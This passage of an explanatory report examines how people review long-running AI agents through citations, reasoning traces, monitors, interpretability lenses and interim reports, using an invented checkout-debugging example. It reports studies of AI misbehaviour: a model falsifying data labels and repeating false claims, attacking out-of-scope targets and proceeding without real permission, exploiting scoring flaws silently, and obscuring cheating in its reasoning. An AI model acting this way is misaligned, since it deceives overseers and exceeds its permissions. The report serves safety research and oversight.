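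The harness can record failures automatically, but the reasons for rejecting an alternative have to come from the agent or from a model that reads the trace afterwards. Things nobody checked leave no event to record, so somebody has to identify them by comparing the scope of a claim with the scope of its evidence, in this case "not involved" with one hour of logs. Writing down assumptions makes this easier. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) represents assumptions separately in the graph, alongside claims and evidence, and records which model version drafted each part and which person approved it. An entry that read "assumes that 15:00 to 16:00 is typical" would have let the engineer find the weak point in the argument immediately.

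TechTarget, a trade publication, distinguishes an audit trail, which records what happened and who approved it, from a decision trail, which also records what the human reviewer saw. If the engineer approves the index after reading only the short report, an investigator needs to know that.

### Kosmos and its linked statements

Kosmos, a research agent from the company Edison Scientific, cites a source for every statement in its final reports. Each source is either a paper or a notebook, a document that contains code and its output. The paper *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) describes runs of up to 12 hours that start from a dataset and a research objective. In each cycle, the agent starts up to ten tasks that analyse data or search the literature, adds summaries of the results to a shared store, and uses the store to propose the next tasks. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code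 and reads 1,500 papers.

The team took 102 statements from three reports it describes as representative and asked expert scientists to judge each as supported or refuted. If an expert was unsure because a statement was unclear, the team clarified it and asked for a definite answer.

| Type of statement | What the experts did | Judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Repeated the analysis on the same data | 85.5% |
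| Literature | Looked for support in published research | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | Judged whether the inference was reasonable, assuming the stated results were correct | 57.9% |
| All | | 79.4% |

These percentages correspond to 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19 statements. With only 19 interpretations, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy is about 36% to 77%. The experts assumed that the underlying results were correct, so they would have counted a sensible interpretation of a wrong result as accurate.

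The experts did not see the code or papers behind the statements, and were instructed not to open the links. The study therefore measured whether statements were true, but not whether each linked source supported its statement. One refuted statement claimed a very strong correlation between two substances in the brains of mice. The expert found a weak, non-significant one and concluded that the agent had apparently mixed up the values for some of the animals. A reader who followed the link would have reached the code containing the mistake, but would have had to check it line by line to notice.

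Kosmos interpreted a small shift in the composition of brain fats, from about 30% to 31%, as a sign of adaptation to cold. The expert accepted the numbers but refuted the interpretation, partly because the untreated mice fell between the two groups.

A typical report contains three or four findings with about 25 claims each. At 79.4% accuracy, roughly 15 to 20 claims per report would be wrong, and the links do not show which. Mitchener and colleagues say that no automated method can reliably identify the wrong ones, so expert review remains slow.

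*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025), an outside test of three Kosmos hypotheses in radiation biology, reported mixed results. It compared each proposed genetic pattern with thousands of randomly chosen genes or gene sets from the same data. One gene, CDO1, predicted part of the response to radiation in breast cancer cells better than 99.6% of random genes. A set of 12 genes helped somewhat to predict the return of prostate cancer, but many random sets had effects at least as large. The third hypothesis, which linked five DNA damage genes to the later response of irradiated cells, failed because 76% of random five-gene sets showed a correlation at least as strong. Three hypotheses are too few to estimate an error rate, and the test used the same datasets as Kosmos. Still, the comparison with random genes revealed a weakness that could not have been found by tracing the hypotheses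 back to the original data.

### Whether citations support the claims

*LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of Chinese legal research reports, divides citation failures into three types: the source does not exist (existence), the report misstates it (fidelity), or it does not apply to the question (applicability). In the checkout run, the record of the agent's payment query exists and the agent read the numbers correctly, but the citation fails on applicability because one quiet hour is weak evidence about a busy Saturday.

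Today's agents mostly cite sources that exist, but those sources often don't support the claims attached to them. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions and had a language model compare each cited page with the claim it was meant to support. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific facts in only 39–77% of cases.

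Longer searches made this worse. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, factual support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links remained valid and relevant. Newer models may do better. The method may also exaggerate the problem, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some the model may not have meant to cover. Even so, a drop this large matters for long runs, because a reviewer who only checks that links work would miss it.

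*OpenBioRQ* (2026) found a similar gap in biomedical research. It tested 4,649 citations to real sources from three models. A language model judged that 37% of the citations supported the claim, 47% partly supported it and 16% did not support it. A second language model judged that 11% did not support it. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they could have missed support in the body of a paper.

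Part of the explanation is that a model can write a statement and attach a source to it through separate processes. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internal workings of a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that the model's decision to add a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

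Claims and sources can also come apart as text passes between agents. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied three open-source research systems in which a main agent writes a report from material that subagents have collected. The cited sources supported 58.7% of claims that needed a citation in Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit, which uses a much smaller model. To locate the errors, the researchers compared each agent's output with its own input and looked for four problems:

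- The input does not support the statement.
- The statement relies on input that had no citation.
- The statement has lost its citation.
- The statement has kept only some of the citations it needs.

The midnight summary in the checkout run would lead to the second problem, because it contains no reference to the payment query.

In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the main agent, and most were citation problems. Telling the main agent not to use uncited information raised the share of supported claims from 64.5% to 69.6% on a set of 50 questions. Replacing the subagents' notes with extracts from the original pages had almost the same effect. The standard errors are three to four percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but neither change is difficult. The automated method agreed with human judges on 76% of 50 test sentences.

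### When the agent selects the evidence

A report's conclusion can be too strong even when every citation offers some support. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing and describe three recurring forms, all of which could occur in the checkout run. An agent may combine separate findings into a conclusion that nobody has tested, for example by concluding from "the query is slow" and "the index helps on the test system" that "the index will fix the live shop". It may extend a result beyond the conditions it came from, for example from one hour of payment logs to all hours. Or it may use conclusive wording such as "ruled out" when the question is still open.

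To measure smoothing, the researchers had one model search a report's cited documents for evidence supporting each main claim and another search them for limits and contrary findings. A third model compared each claim with both sets of evidence and scored it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. On one set of research questions, 27% of claims by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or higher, which the researchers consider materially misleading. The figure was just over half for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The scores involve some judgement, and when the scoring model gave a claim 3 or higher, a human judge agreed only 62% of the time.

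The agents often cited pages they had not opened. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of its cited pages and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mainly from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters, which can easily leave out a study's limitations. The researchers then gave both models the full documents and told them to match the strength of their claims to the evidence. The share of claims with a score of 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions helped much less.

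Even this test depends on the agent's choice of evidence, because the model that looks for contrary findings sees only the documents the report cites. If an agent cites five favourable studies and omits five unfavourable ones, its claim can still receive a good score. In the checkout run, a second model that reads only the 20:04 result could object that one hour is not enough, but it could not find the delays on Saturday. To find those, it would need access to all the payment logs and an instruction to look for evidence that the provider is at fault.

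## Whether displayed reasoning shows how the agent decided

An evidence graph can show the engineer that the agent dropped the payment provider after looking at one quiet hour, but not why it didn't look further. Many interfaces display text labelled "reasoning" or "thinking" that seems to explain such choices. Some of that text comes from the model before it acts, some from a different model, and some from the same model hours later.

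### Four texts that interfaces present as reasoning

Suppose the engineer in the invented run had remarked in the instruction that the fault was probably in the shop's own code. Four texts about the agent's decision at 20:05 might then read as follows:

| Text | Origin | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning trace | The model writes it before it acts | No delays from 15:00 to 16:00. Quiet hour, so weak. But the engineer suspects our own code. Discount codes next. |
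| Reasoning summary | Usually a second model condenses the trace | Reviewed payment data and chose the next area to examine. |
| Commentary | The model writes it to the user between tool calls | The payment logs show no delays. I'm looking at the discount codes next. |
| Later explanation | The model writes it when somebody asks afterwards | I ruled out the payment provider by analysing its response times. |

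The summary leaves out both the weakness of the evidence and the engineer's remark, which appear only in the raw trace. Commentary is ordinary output that the model writes for a reader, and developers train such output to please readers. The later explanation is the furthest removed from the decision. By the next morning, compaction has left only the phrase "payment provider ruled out" in the prompt, so the model would be guessing about the evening before.

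A later explanation can also repeat an earlier falsehood. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task set by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction.

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally show customers summaries of their main models' reasoning and keep the raw traces private. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, can read the raw trace. For closed models, even professional testers depend on the developer for access. Apollo had a version of Astra with visible reasoning for two of its three days of testing. Apollo had no access to the reasoning of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the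 older GPT-5.5.

### How researchers test faithfulness

A false reasoning trace can be as coherent as a true one, so researchers test faithfulness by changing the model's input rather than only reading the trace. In the usual test, a model answers a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions it. If a hint changes 200 answers and 50 of those traces mention the hint, the measured faithfulness is 25%. Some answers would have changed anyway because output varies from run to run, so careful researchers estimate that share and correct for it.

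The best-known results come from Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 with six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and an answer the model had supposedly obtained without authorization. When the models used a hint, Claude's traces mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and R1's 39%. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

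Chen and colleagues also trained models in six settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases. In five of the six settings, they mentioned the flaw in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

These models are now old, and hint tests have limits with any model. A trace that omits the hint may still describe real steps, so some researchers call it incomplete rather than unfaithful. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports that the result also depends on the classifier, the program that decides whether a trace counts as mentioning the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that faithfulness varies with where and how a cue reaches the model. This matters for agents because their prompts mix the user's words with tool results and old summaries.

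*Lie to Me* (2026) describes an older method in which researchers cut the reasoning trace short, insert a mistake or reword it, and see whether the answer changes. If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning has been corrupted, the answer probably did not depend on that text. These experiments suggest that a model's faithfulness varies with the task and with how the reasoning is structured.

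In the invented run, the engineer's remark about the shop's own code was an unplanned hint. The remark could be missing from a single trace even if it influenced the agent. To find out whether it did, the engineer would have to restart the agent from 20:04 several times with the remark and several times without it, then compare how often the agent looked at more payment data.

### Measurements on newer models

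Faithfulness still varies widely between models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study by Young of 12 open-weight models, in which faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its score better than its size did.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* measures something slightly different, monitorability, which it defines as how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as deception. An unfaithful trace can still help a monitor, for example if it never mentions a hint but contains a calculation that makes sense only with the hint.

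The Astra system card applies this approach to questions and to tasks with tools. Astra does a task, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acts as the monitor and answers a question about what Astra did. In some tests, the question is whether a hint influenced Astra's answer. In others, it is which steps Astra took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether Astra cheated on a coding task. OpenAI scores the monitor with g-mean², which multiplies the share of real cases it detects by the share of harmless cases it correctly clears. A monitor that detects 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags every case scores zero.

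The monitor worked from the reasoning alone, the actions and outputs alone, or everything together. With the reasoning alone, it did worse on Astra than on Sol for most reasoning lengths. It also did worse on Astra with everything together, but better with the actions and outputs alone. Most of the gap in the reasoning-only results came from Astra writing less reasoning, including traces that were empty or nearly empty. Much of that gap closed when OpenAI compared traces of similar length.

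In a set of health questions that included a patient's opinion as a hint, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, even when the reasoning was longer. Astra's final answers mentioned the hint more often than Sol's did, so on these questions a reader would have learned more from the answer than from the reasoning. In coding tasks that Astra could pass only by breaking a constraint, its reasoning often described the workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol's more openly described it as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI finds Astra's wording more ambiguous but does not regard it as proof of deliberate concealment.

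The action scores also need careful interpretation. When OpenAI looked at individual cases, it found that several of Astra's apparent gains came from the monitor misjudging Sol, and one came from Astra hiding a violation less skilfully. Both the tests and the monitor model are OpenAI's own. OpenAI has published part of the test data and code so that other developers can report comparable results.

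### Do the written steps do any work?

Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens* (2025) that nobody should read the text a model produces before its answer as reasoning. Their main evidence comes from small models trained to find routes through mazes. The training examples included step-by-step records from A*, a search algorithm whose every step can be checked by software. The trained models often reached a correct route after invalid steps. Models trained on records from unrelated mazes did about as well as models trained on records that matched their mazes, and sometimes better. The extra text clearly helped the models, but apparently not because of what it meant.

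Work on large models gives some support to the view that the displayed reasoning has no effect on the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites one study which found that models settle on an answer before they write the reasoning. In another study, researchers corrupted individual steps and found that this stopped affecting the answer 70–85% of the way through the text. The last part of a trace may therefore have no effect on the answer. But the same result implies that the earlier steps did affect it, which is hard to reconcile with that view.

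Some evidence suggests that displayed reasoning does show how an agent decided when the problem takes many steps. A standard model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so when a problem needs more steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Von Arx and Deng of METR tested this in 2025 by repeating the hint experiment with hints that were useless without a long calculation. When models used these hints, the calculation almost always appeared in the trace. OpenAI's tests support this view, since monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that could see only actions. OpenAI has also found no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning that a task requires it to write out.

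The two sides are partly talking about different things. The maze models were small and learned to imitate records from another program, whereas a large agent writes its own text. Kambhampati and colleagues give good reasons not to assume that a trace faithfully records a model's reasoning. But a monitor only needs the trace to help predict what an agent is doing, and they don't show that it is useless for that.

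How far a reviewer can rely on a trace therefore depends a good deal on whether the decision required written steps. If the checkout agent compares the response times of six releases to find where the slowdown began, its trace probably contains the comparison. Deciding to stop investigating the payment provider requires no calculation, so the model could pick the next tool call immediately and write any reason that fits. Decisions to stop looking are often of this kind, and they are the ones a reviewer most needs explained.

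Newer models also need written steps for fewer tasks. OpenAI found that Astra, when prevented from reasoning in text, could do far more than earlier models, including solving problems that demand an immediate numerical answer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that the length of task a model can manage without reasoning may have grown about tenfold with Astra. The argument from necessity still holds for the hardest tasks, but it applies to less of an agent's ordinary work than it did in 2025.

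### What makes the text less informative

Researchers usually measure faithfulness on raw traces. A customer who sees only a summary will normally learn less, because the summarizing model can drop a doubt or a hint and has no access to anything missing from the trace. If an influence appears in 25% of raw traces, it will probably appear in fewer of the summaries.

The raw text can be hard to read even when it is complete. *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage of reasoning that omits most small words and ends "Many details. Hard." The commenter who quoted it thought the model had learned to save space. The passage is still mostly coherent, but a reviewer reading thousands of such lines may miss a step, and a summarizing model may misread one.

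Training can also make displayed reasoning a less reliable guide to behaviour. If a grader, a model that scores transcripts during training, gives higher marks to reasoning that looks careful or innocent, the trained model learns to write reasoning that looks that way without necessarily changing its behaviour. In early 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a coding model for reasoning about cheating. Much of the cheating continued, but the reasoning showed less sign of it.

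Developers can apply this pressure by accident. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the safety research group Redwood Research, discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders had scored the reasoning in some of the training of recent models. ("CoT" is chain of thought, or the reasoning trace, and "RL" is reinforcement learning, or training by reward.) Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis that this had not damaged monitorability in those training runs, but the mistake shows that a policy of not grading the reasoning depends on software that enforces it correctly.

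The effect of training that rewards only correct answers is less clear. Chen and colleagues found that this training improved faithfulness at first and then stopped helping. A 2026 study cited in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* found that it lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy stayed the same. The studies used different models and measures, so developers can't use either result to predict how their next training run will affect faithfulness.

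### OpenAI's statements on GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what its reasoning looks like and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI adds that the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to avoid detection, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions.

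Monitorability also fell in the standard tests, where nobody gave Astra such an instruction, which weakens the first caveat. The second caveat depends on alignment tests that Astra may recognize as tests. In Apollo's exercises, Astra mentioned being under evaluation in its reasoning in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting Apollo reported and 41.1% at the second-highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

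OpenAI has not explained the decline. It is "fairly confident" that there were "no significant direct CoT grading pressures", meaning that automated graders did not reward or punish the reasoning itself to any significant degree. This does not rule out that a grader saw the reasoning, or that there was indirect pressure, since training that rewards good answers can change the text that precedes them. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its reasoning, unlike that of earlier models, grew during training, along with its ability to work without written reasoning. OpenAI had concluded in an earlier monitorability study that training at the scale of the time did not appear to do meaningful damage, but that conclusion now looks out of date.

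Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes outside experts' alarm at Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before writing anything. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The experts mainly worried that other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

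OpenAI expects that further declines of this size would soon make it much less confident in its monitoring. It promises not to accept a decline beyond "a limit" without new ways of showing that a model is safe, but does not specify the limit. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it now measures monitorability during training as well as before deployment.

### Comparing the text with recorded actions

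A reviewer who has both the trace of operations and the reasoning can check the reasoning against the trace. If the checkout agent's reasoning refers to "the whole afternoon" of payment data, the span at 20:04 shows that this is wrong. Software can do some of this checking by matching each file, time range or test mentioned in the reasoning with the tool calls.

Comparing an agent's reasoning with its actions can reveal things that neither shows alone. AISI placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to be switched on by mistake. In a group of runs likely to produce violations, Astra considered the limits of the assignment in its reasoning every time, yet often attacked targets outside them. Someone who read only the reasoning might have taken this attention to the limits as a good sign. Astra also often asked the user for permission, received only automated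 replies and sometimes proceeded anyway. In some of those cases, its raw reasoning shows that it had recognized the replies as automated, which its actions alone could not have shown.

According to OpenAI, actions alone are enough to identify many of the worst violations, because a highly destructive command is incriminating without any explanation. Actions are much less informative about subtle failures, where an accidental failure and a deliberate one can look identical. In the invented run, the actions confirm that the agent queried one hour and moved on, but it could have been careless, influenced by the engineer's remark, or short of time. If the displayed reasoning matches the actions, that supports its account of events but not the motive it gives.

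### Watson and models that write no reasoning

Some models answer without producing a reasoning trace. Asking such a model to think aloud changes the prompt, which can change the answer. *Watson* (Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to avoid this problem, is a program that reconstructs possible reasoning after the model has answered.

Watson gives a second copy of the model the original prompt and answer and has it write steps that might connect them. Watson then removes parts of the prompt one at a time to measure how much each part affected the original answer. Another model rejects any reconstruction that neglects the influential parts or dwells on unimportant ones. Once at least ten reconstructions have passed, Watson summarizes what they have in common.

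In one example, a coding agent was looking for a bug in Django, a web framework. Watson's reconstruction suggested that the agent was concentrating on a test file. A developer told the agent that the fix was not in any test file, and on the next attempt it found the right place. But the developer already knew roughly where the fix belonged, so the example does not show that the reconstruction alone would have been enough.

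Rombaut and colleagues then automated the process and compared hints based on the reconstruction with hints based only on the agent's answer. One coding agent found the right location in 75 of 103 tasks with the reconstruction-based hints and in 71 with the answer-based hints. Another found it in 34 of 57 tasks with the former and 33 with the latter. Neither difference was statistically significant.

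Rombaut and colleagues also compared Watson's output with the written reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. In 212 of the 307 cases where the model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning, a judging model rated the two accounts equivalent. They suggest that where the accounts differ, Watson's may be more accurate because Watson checks which parts of the prompt mattered. The experiment doesn't establish that, because Qwen3-8B may have worked differently in the two modes. Watson's reconstructions are best treated as hypotheses about a decision, which a reviewer can test by changing the input.

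### Reading the model's internal representations

A more direct check is to examine the model's internal computation instead of its text. As a model processes each token, it passes a long list of numbers from layer to layer, which researchers can try to translate into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, introduces a method for this called the Jacobian lens.

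The researchers first measured how a small change in the numbers at a given layer affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 varied prompts to obtain a table of numbers, *J*, for each layer. To interpret the numbers *h* at some point in a run, they calculate:

```
word scores = softmax( W × norm( J × h ) )
```

*J* converts *h* into the form used in the final layer, and norm rescales the result. *W* is the model's own table that turns final-layer numbers into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are those the model is inclined to write now or later. Averaging over many prompts separates this general tendency from the effects of any single context.

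The lens can reveal things that are absent from the output. The researchers forced Claude Sonnet 4.5 to begin its answer with an option it otherwise rejected. The model then argued for that option in 88% of cases, but right after the forced choice, the lens strongly showed the word "BUT". Another test used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 even for unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim.

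These results are promising, but in the second test the researchers had a list of suspicious words to look for, which an investigator of an ordinary run would not have. The lens produces single tokens, so a concept such as "prompt injection" appears in pieces. It also doesn't show how concepts relate. For example, "payment", "quiet" and "skip" would be suggestive at 20:05, but they would not show whether the agent skipped the provider because the hour was quiet or in spite of it. Some readings make no sense to a human, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

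Another obstacle is that the calculation needs the numbers inside the model, which customers of a closed model never receive. The calculation takes little compute, but the shop's engineer could use the lens only with an open-weight model or with the developer's help.

The paper's experiments show that a model can carry out routine, well-practised computations without using the representations the lens reads. The researchers cannot predict in general which computations those will be, and they do not claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring. If abandoning a suspect after one clean result is routine for the checkout agent's model, the lens may show nothing useful about the decision.

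## Reporting plans and interim findings while work continues

In the invented checkout run, the engineer checks on the agent at ten in the evening and needs a report accurate enough to act on while there is still time to change what the agent does overnight.

Products differ widely in what they show while an agent is working. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) compares three products as they worked in 2025. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, showed very little by default and gave details on request. Manus, a general-purpose agent, reported every step. Perplexity, a search service, listed its planned steps but did not show intermediate results.

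### Six ways to show work in progress

| Form | What produces it | What a reviewer can do with it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editable plan | The model, before it starts work | Correct the approach before the agent spends hours on it | The agent ignores an edit or drifts away from the plan |
| Live activity list | The harness, from the tool calls | See which files and systems the agent uses, and stop it | Hundreds of lines, or short lines without the telling detail |
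| Screenshots | The tool that controls the browser or screen | Check what the agent had in front of it | Many near-identical images that don't explain why a page mattered |
| Progress file | The model, in its working folder | Pick up the thread after hours away | It goes out of date and omits whatever the model thought unimportant |
| Status message | Fixed text in the harness, or a line from a model | See that the run is still alive | The same words cover progress and a stall |
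| Interim finding | The model, from its evidence so far | Judge the direction of the work and change it | Readers remember it as a conclusion |

The activity list and screenshots come from actual operations, so they usually show accurately what the agent did, but they don't show why. A plan, progress file or interim finding can include the reason, but it is the model's own account and may be wrong, so it helps to show the activity list beside it.

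Anthropic's written handoffs from one agent to the next are a kind of progress file. A handoff can leave out what the earlier agent tried and abandoned and still let the next agent continue the work, but a human reviewer needs that information too.

After Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2026, users reported that the model sometimes thought for so long that the interface appeared frozen. Without status messages, they could not tell whether the model was working or the program had crashed.

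### How Magentic-UI combines them

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that puts most of these forms on one screen. A main agent, the Orchestrator, assigns work to other agents that browse the web, run code or manage files. It first asks the user about anything unclear in the request, then writes a plan. Each step has a title, details and the name of the agent that will carry it out. The user can edit steps directly or ask for changes in the chat, and no work on the plan begins until the user accepts it. The plan is in ordinary language because the user and the agents both work from it. Program code could be more flexible, but fewer people could read it.

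Once work starts, the session view shows text updates in one half and the agent's live browser in the other. Each plan step has a banner that lists the agent's actions and collapses when the step is complete. A progress bar shows how many steps are complete. The user can pause the agent, or take over by clicking in its browser, and then tell it what has changed. Since people may run several tasks at once, a side panel marks the ones that need input.

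The progress bar depends on a record called the progress ledger. In each round of work, the Orchestrator records whether the current step is complete, whether the plan needs replacing, and which agent should do what next. When it judges a step complete, it moves to the next one. A full bar therefore means that the model considers the work done, even if nobody has checked it. The bar also shows little detail, because the median plan had two steps on three of the four sets of test tasks. For a typical task in those sets, the bar would move once before the end.

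Running time may be more informative. On one set of web tasks, the median successful run took 114 seconds and the median failed run took 237. Failed runs probably took longer because the agent kept trying different approaches. A run that takes much longer than similar ones is worth checking, though many slow runs succeed.

Mozannar and colleagues had a language model play the user on 162 research questions to estimate how much human help improves agents' performance. The agents, which used GPT-4o, solved 30.3% of the questions alone and 51.9% with a simulated user that had a human-written solution plan for each question. The gain is large, but in 18% of the tasks the agents produced no final answer and the simulated user supplied one. The result supports giving a weak agent a well-informed helper, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of seeing and editing a plan.

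Twelve people then used the system for an hour each. They had three tasks running at the same time: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and comparing an aquarium's annual and daily ticket prices. The system scored 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, but only five people said they would like to use it often.

The participants' complaints cover most of the failures in the table. Three were disappointed that the agent had not adopted their changes to the plan. Five found that the plans were wordy or packed several ideas into one step, and three thought the reasoning text was too long. Two found the screenshots repetitive, though one of them still valued screenshots for catching up after losing focus. Four participants found it easy to return to a task the agent had continued without them, and two found it hard. Two asked for a summary of each task's status, and four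 wanted to change a completed step and rerun the task from there.

The display let one participant see that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website. The participant remarked that this defeated the purpose, but added, "I'm just gonna trust it."

The agents in this study ran on models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But losing track of the work is likely to become a bigger problem as runs grow from minutes to hours.

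### An interim report for the checkout run

At 22:00 in the invented run, a status message might read "still analysing logs". That could be perfectly true, but it would be just as true if the agent had been stuck for an hour, and the engineer can't do anything with it. An interim report for the same moment might look like this:

| Part | Invented entry, 22:00 |
|---|---|
| Finding so far | A query added in Thursday's release probably causes most of the delay |
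| Evidence | The code change (20:41) and the query plan, which reads the entire order table (21:16) |
| Evidence against | Eleven checkouts were slow on Wednesday, before the release |
| Confidence | High that the query reads the whole table; moderate that this explains the delay, since no test has measured a checkout without it |
| Still open | Payment provider: no delays from 15:00 to 16:00, other hours unchecked. Discount codes: set aside at 20:41, never tested |
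| Next step | Load test with an index on the test system |
| Decision you can change now | Whether to check the payment logs for busy hours before the load test |

The engineer knows that the shop is quiet between three and four in the afternoon, which the agent may not know. One line of the report is enough for the engineer to connect this with what the agent reported, reply "check Saturday afternoon first" and go to bed. In an earlier version of this example, the engineer had only "still analysing logs" to go on, and sent a message at ten telling the agent to concentrate on the database. That was a reasonable guess, but it made the gap in the payment check less likely to be found.

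The confidence entry gives a reason for each level because tests by Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the level alone is of little use. The engineer can check a reason such as "No test has measured a checkout without it", but not a bare "80% confident".

Agents are most likely to leave out the last row, which takes some judgement to write. It has to describe a choice that is still open, that the engineer knows enough to make, and that would be harder to change in the morning. If there is no such choice, the agent can say so, and the engineer can stop reading.

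### An experiment with talking cars

The best controlled evidence on mid-run updates comes from Kirmayr and colleagues, who compared a voice assistant that reported on its work with one that stayed silent. In a mock-up of a car, 45 people recruited from a car company read out requests such as finding a contact's address in an email, driving there on the fastest route and adding a charging stop if the battery would run low. The researchers had built a working assistant, but the experiment used a script that imitated it so that every participant got the same responses at the same moments.

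The silent version clicked, displayed "I am planning" and gave one detailed answer at the end. The other version announced its planned steps and their results every five seconds, by voice and on a screen, and ended with a shorter summary. The researchers timed the two versions to finish speaking at the same moment, so neither was faster.

Each participant completed eight tasks, one for every combination of version, length and situation. The shorter tasks had three steps and took 26 seconds, and the longer ones had six steps and took 45 seconds. In half the tasks the participant just sat in the car, while in the other half they also had to keep a simulated car in its lane by correcting a steady sideways drift with mouse clicks. This dual-task design tests whether updates become a burden when something else needs attention.

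| Measure | Average change with updates | 95% confidence interval | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived speed (1 to 7) | +1.2 | 0.90 to 1.54 | Large |
| User experience (−3 to 3) | +0.15 | 0.06 to 0.24 | Medium |
| Trust (1 to 7) | +0.3 | 0.01 to 0.60 | Small |
| Workload (0 to 100) | −4.4 | −8.54 to −0.35 | Small |

Updates also reduced the effect of a longer wait on how fast the system seemed. From the shorter to the longer tasks, speed ratings fell from 4.10 to 3.62 for the silent version but only from 5.19 to 4.97 for the talking version. Updates lowered workload too, although the researchers had expected frequent announcements to be tiring. Most of the drop came from lower frustration, and mental demand and time pressure did not change significantly. Driving made no consistent difference to any of the results.

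The trust result needs care because its confidence interval almost reaches zero. More importantly, the script contained no errors, so the experiment shows only that updates raise trust in an assistant that works. It can't rule out that updates raise trust just as much in an assistant that makes mistakes.

In interviews afterwards, participants said they wanted full detail at first and less as they came to trust the assistant. They wanted the detail back when a request was new, ambiguous or risky. Most would let the assistant choose a fast-food stop without asking but wanted it to check with them before contacting anyone. Many also wanted a way to mute it.

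The experiment covers waits of less than a minute, and Kirmayr and colleagues say their advice probably doesn't extend to agents that work for many minutes, because constant updates over that time would overwhelm people. The largest effect is the least relevant to an overnight run, since nobody is waiting for it to finish. The interviews are more useful here, because participants found the same information easier to absorb in small pieces than in one "dump" at the end. An overnight run produces much more information to absorb than planning a route to a charging station.

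The researchers argue that updates need more content than "working on it". This is plausible, and they cite earlier work in which explaining a delay increased trust but merely announcing it did not. However, their own experiment did not include a version with simple progress signals, so they have not tested the comparison directly.

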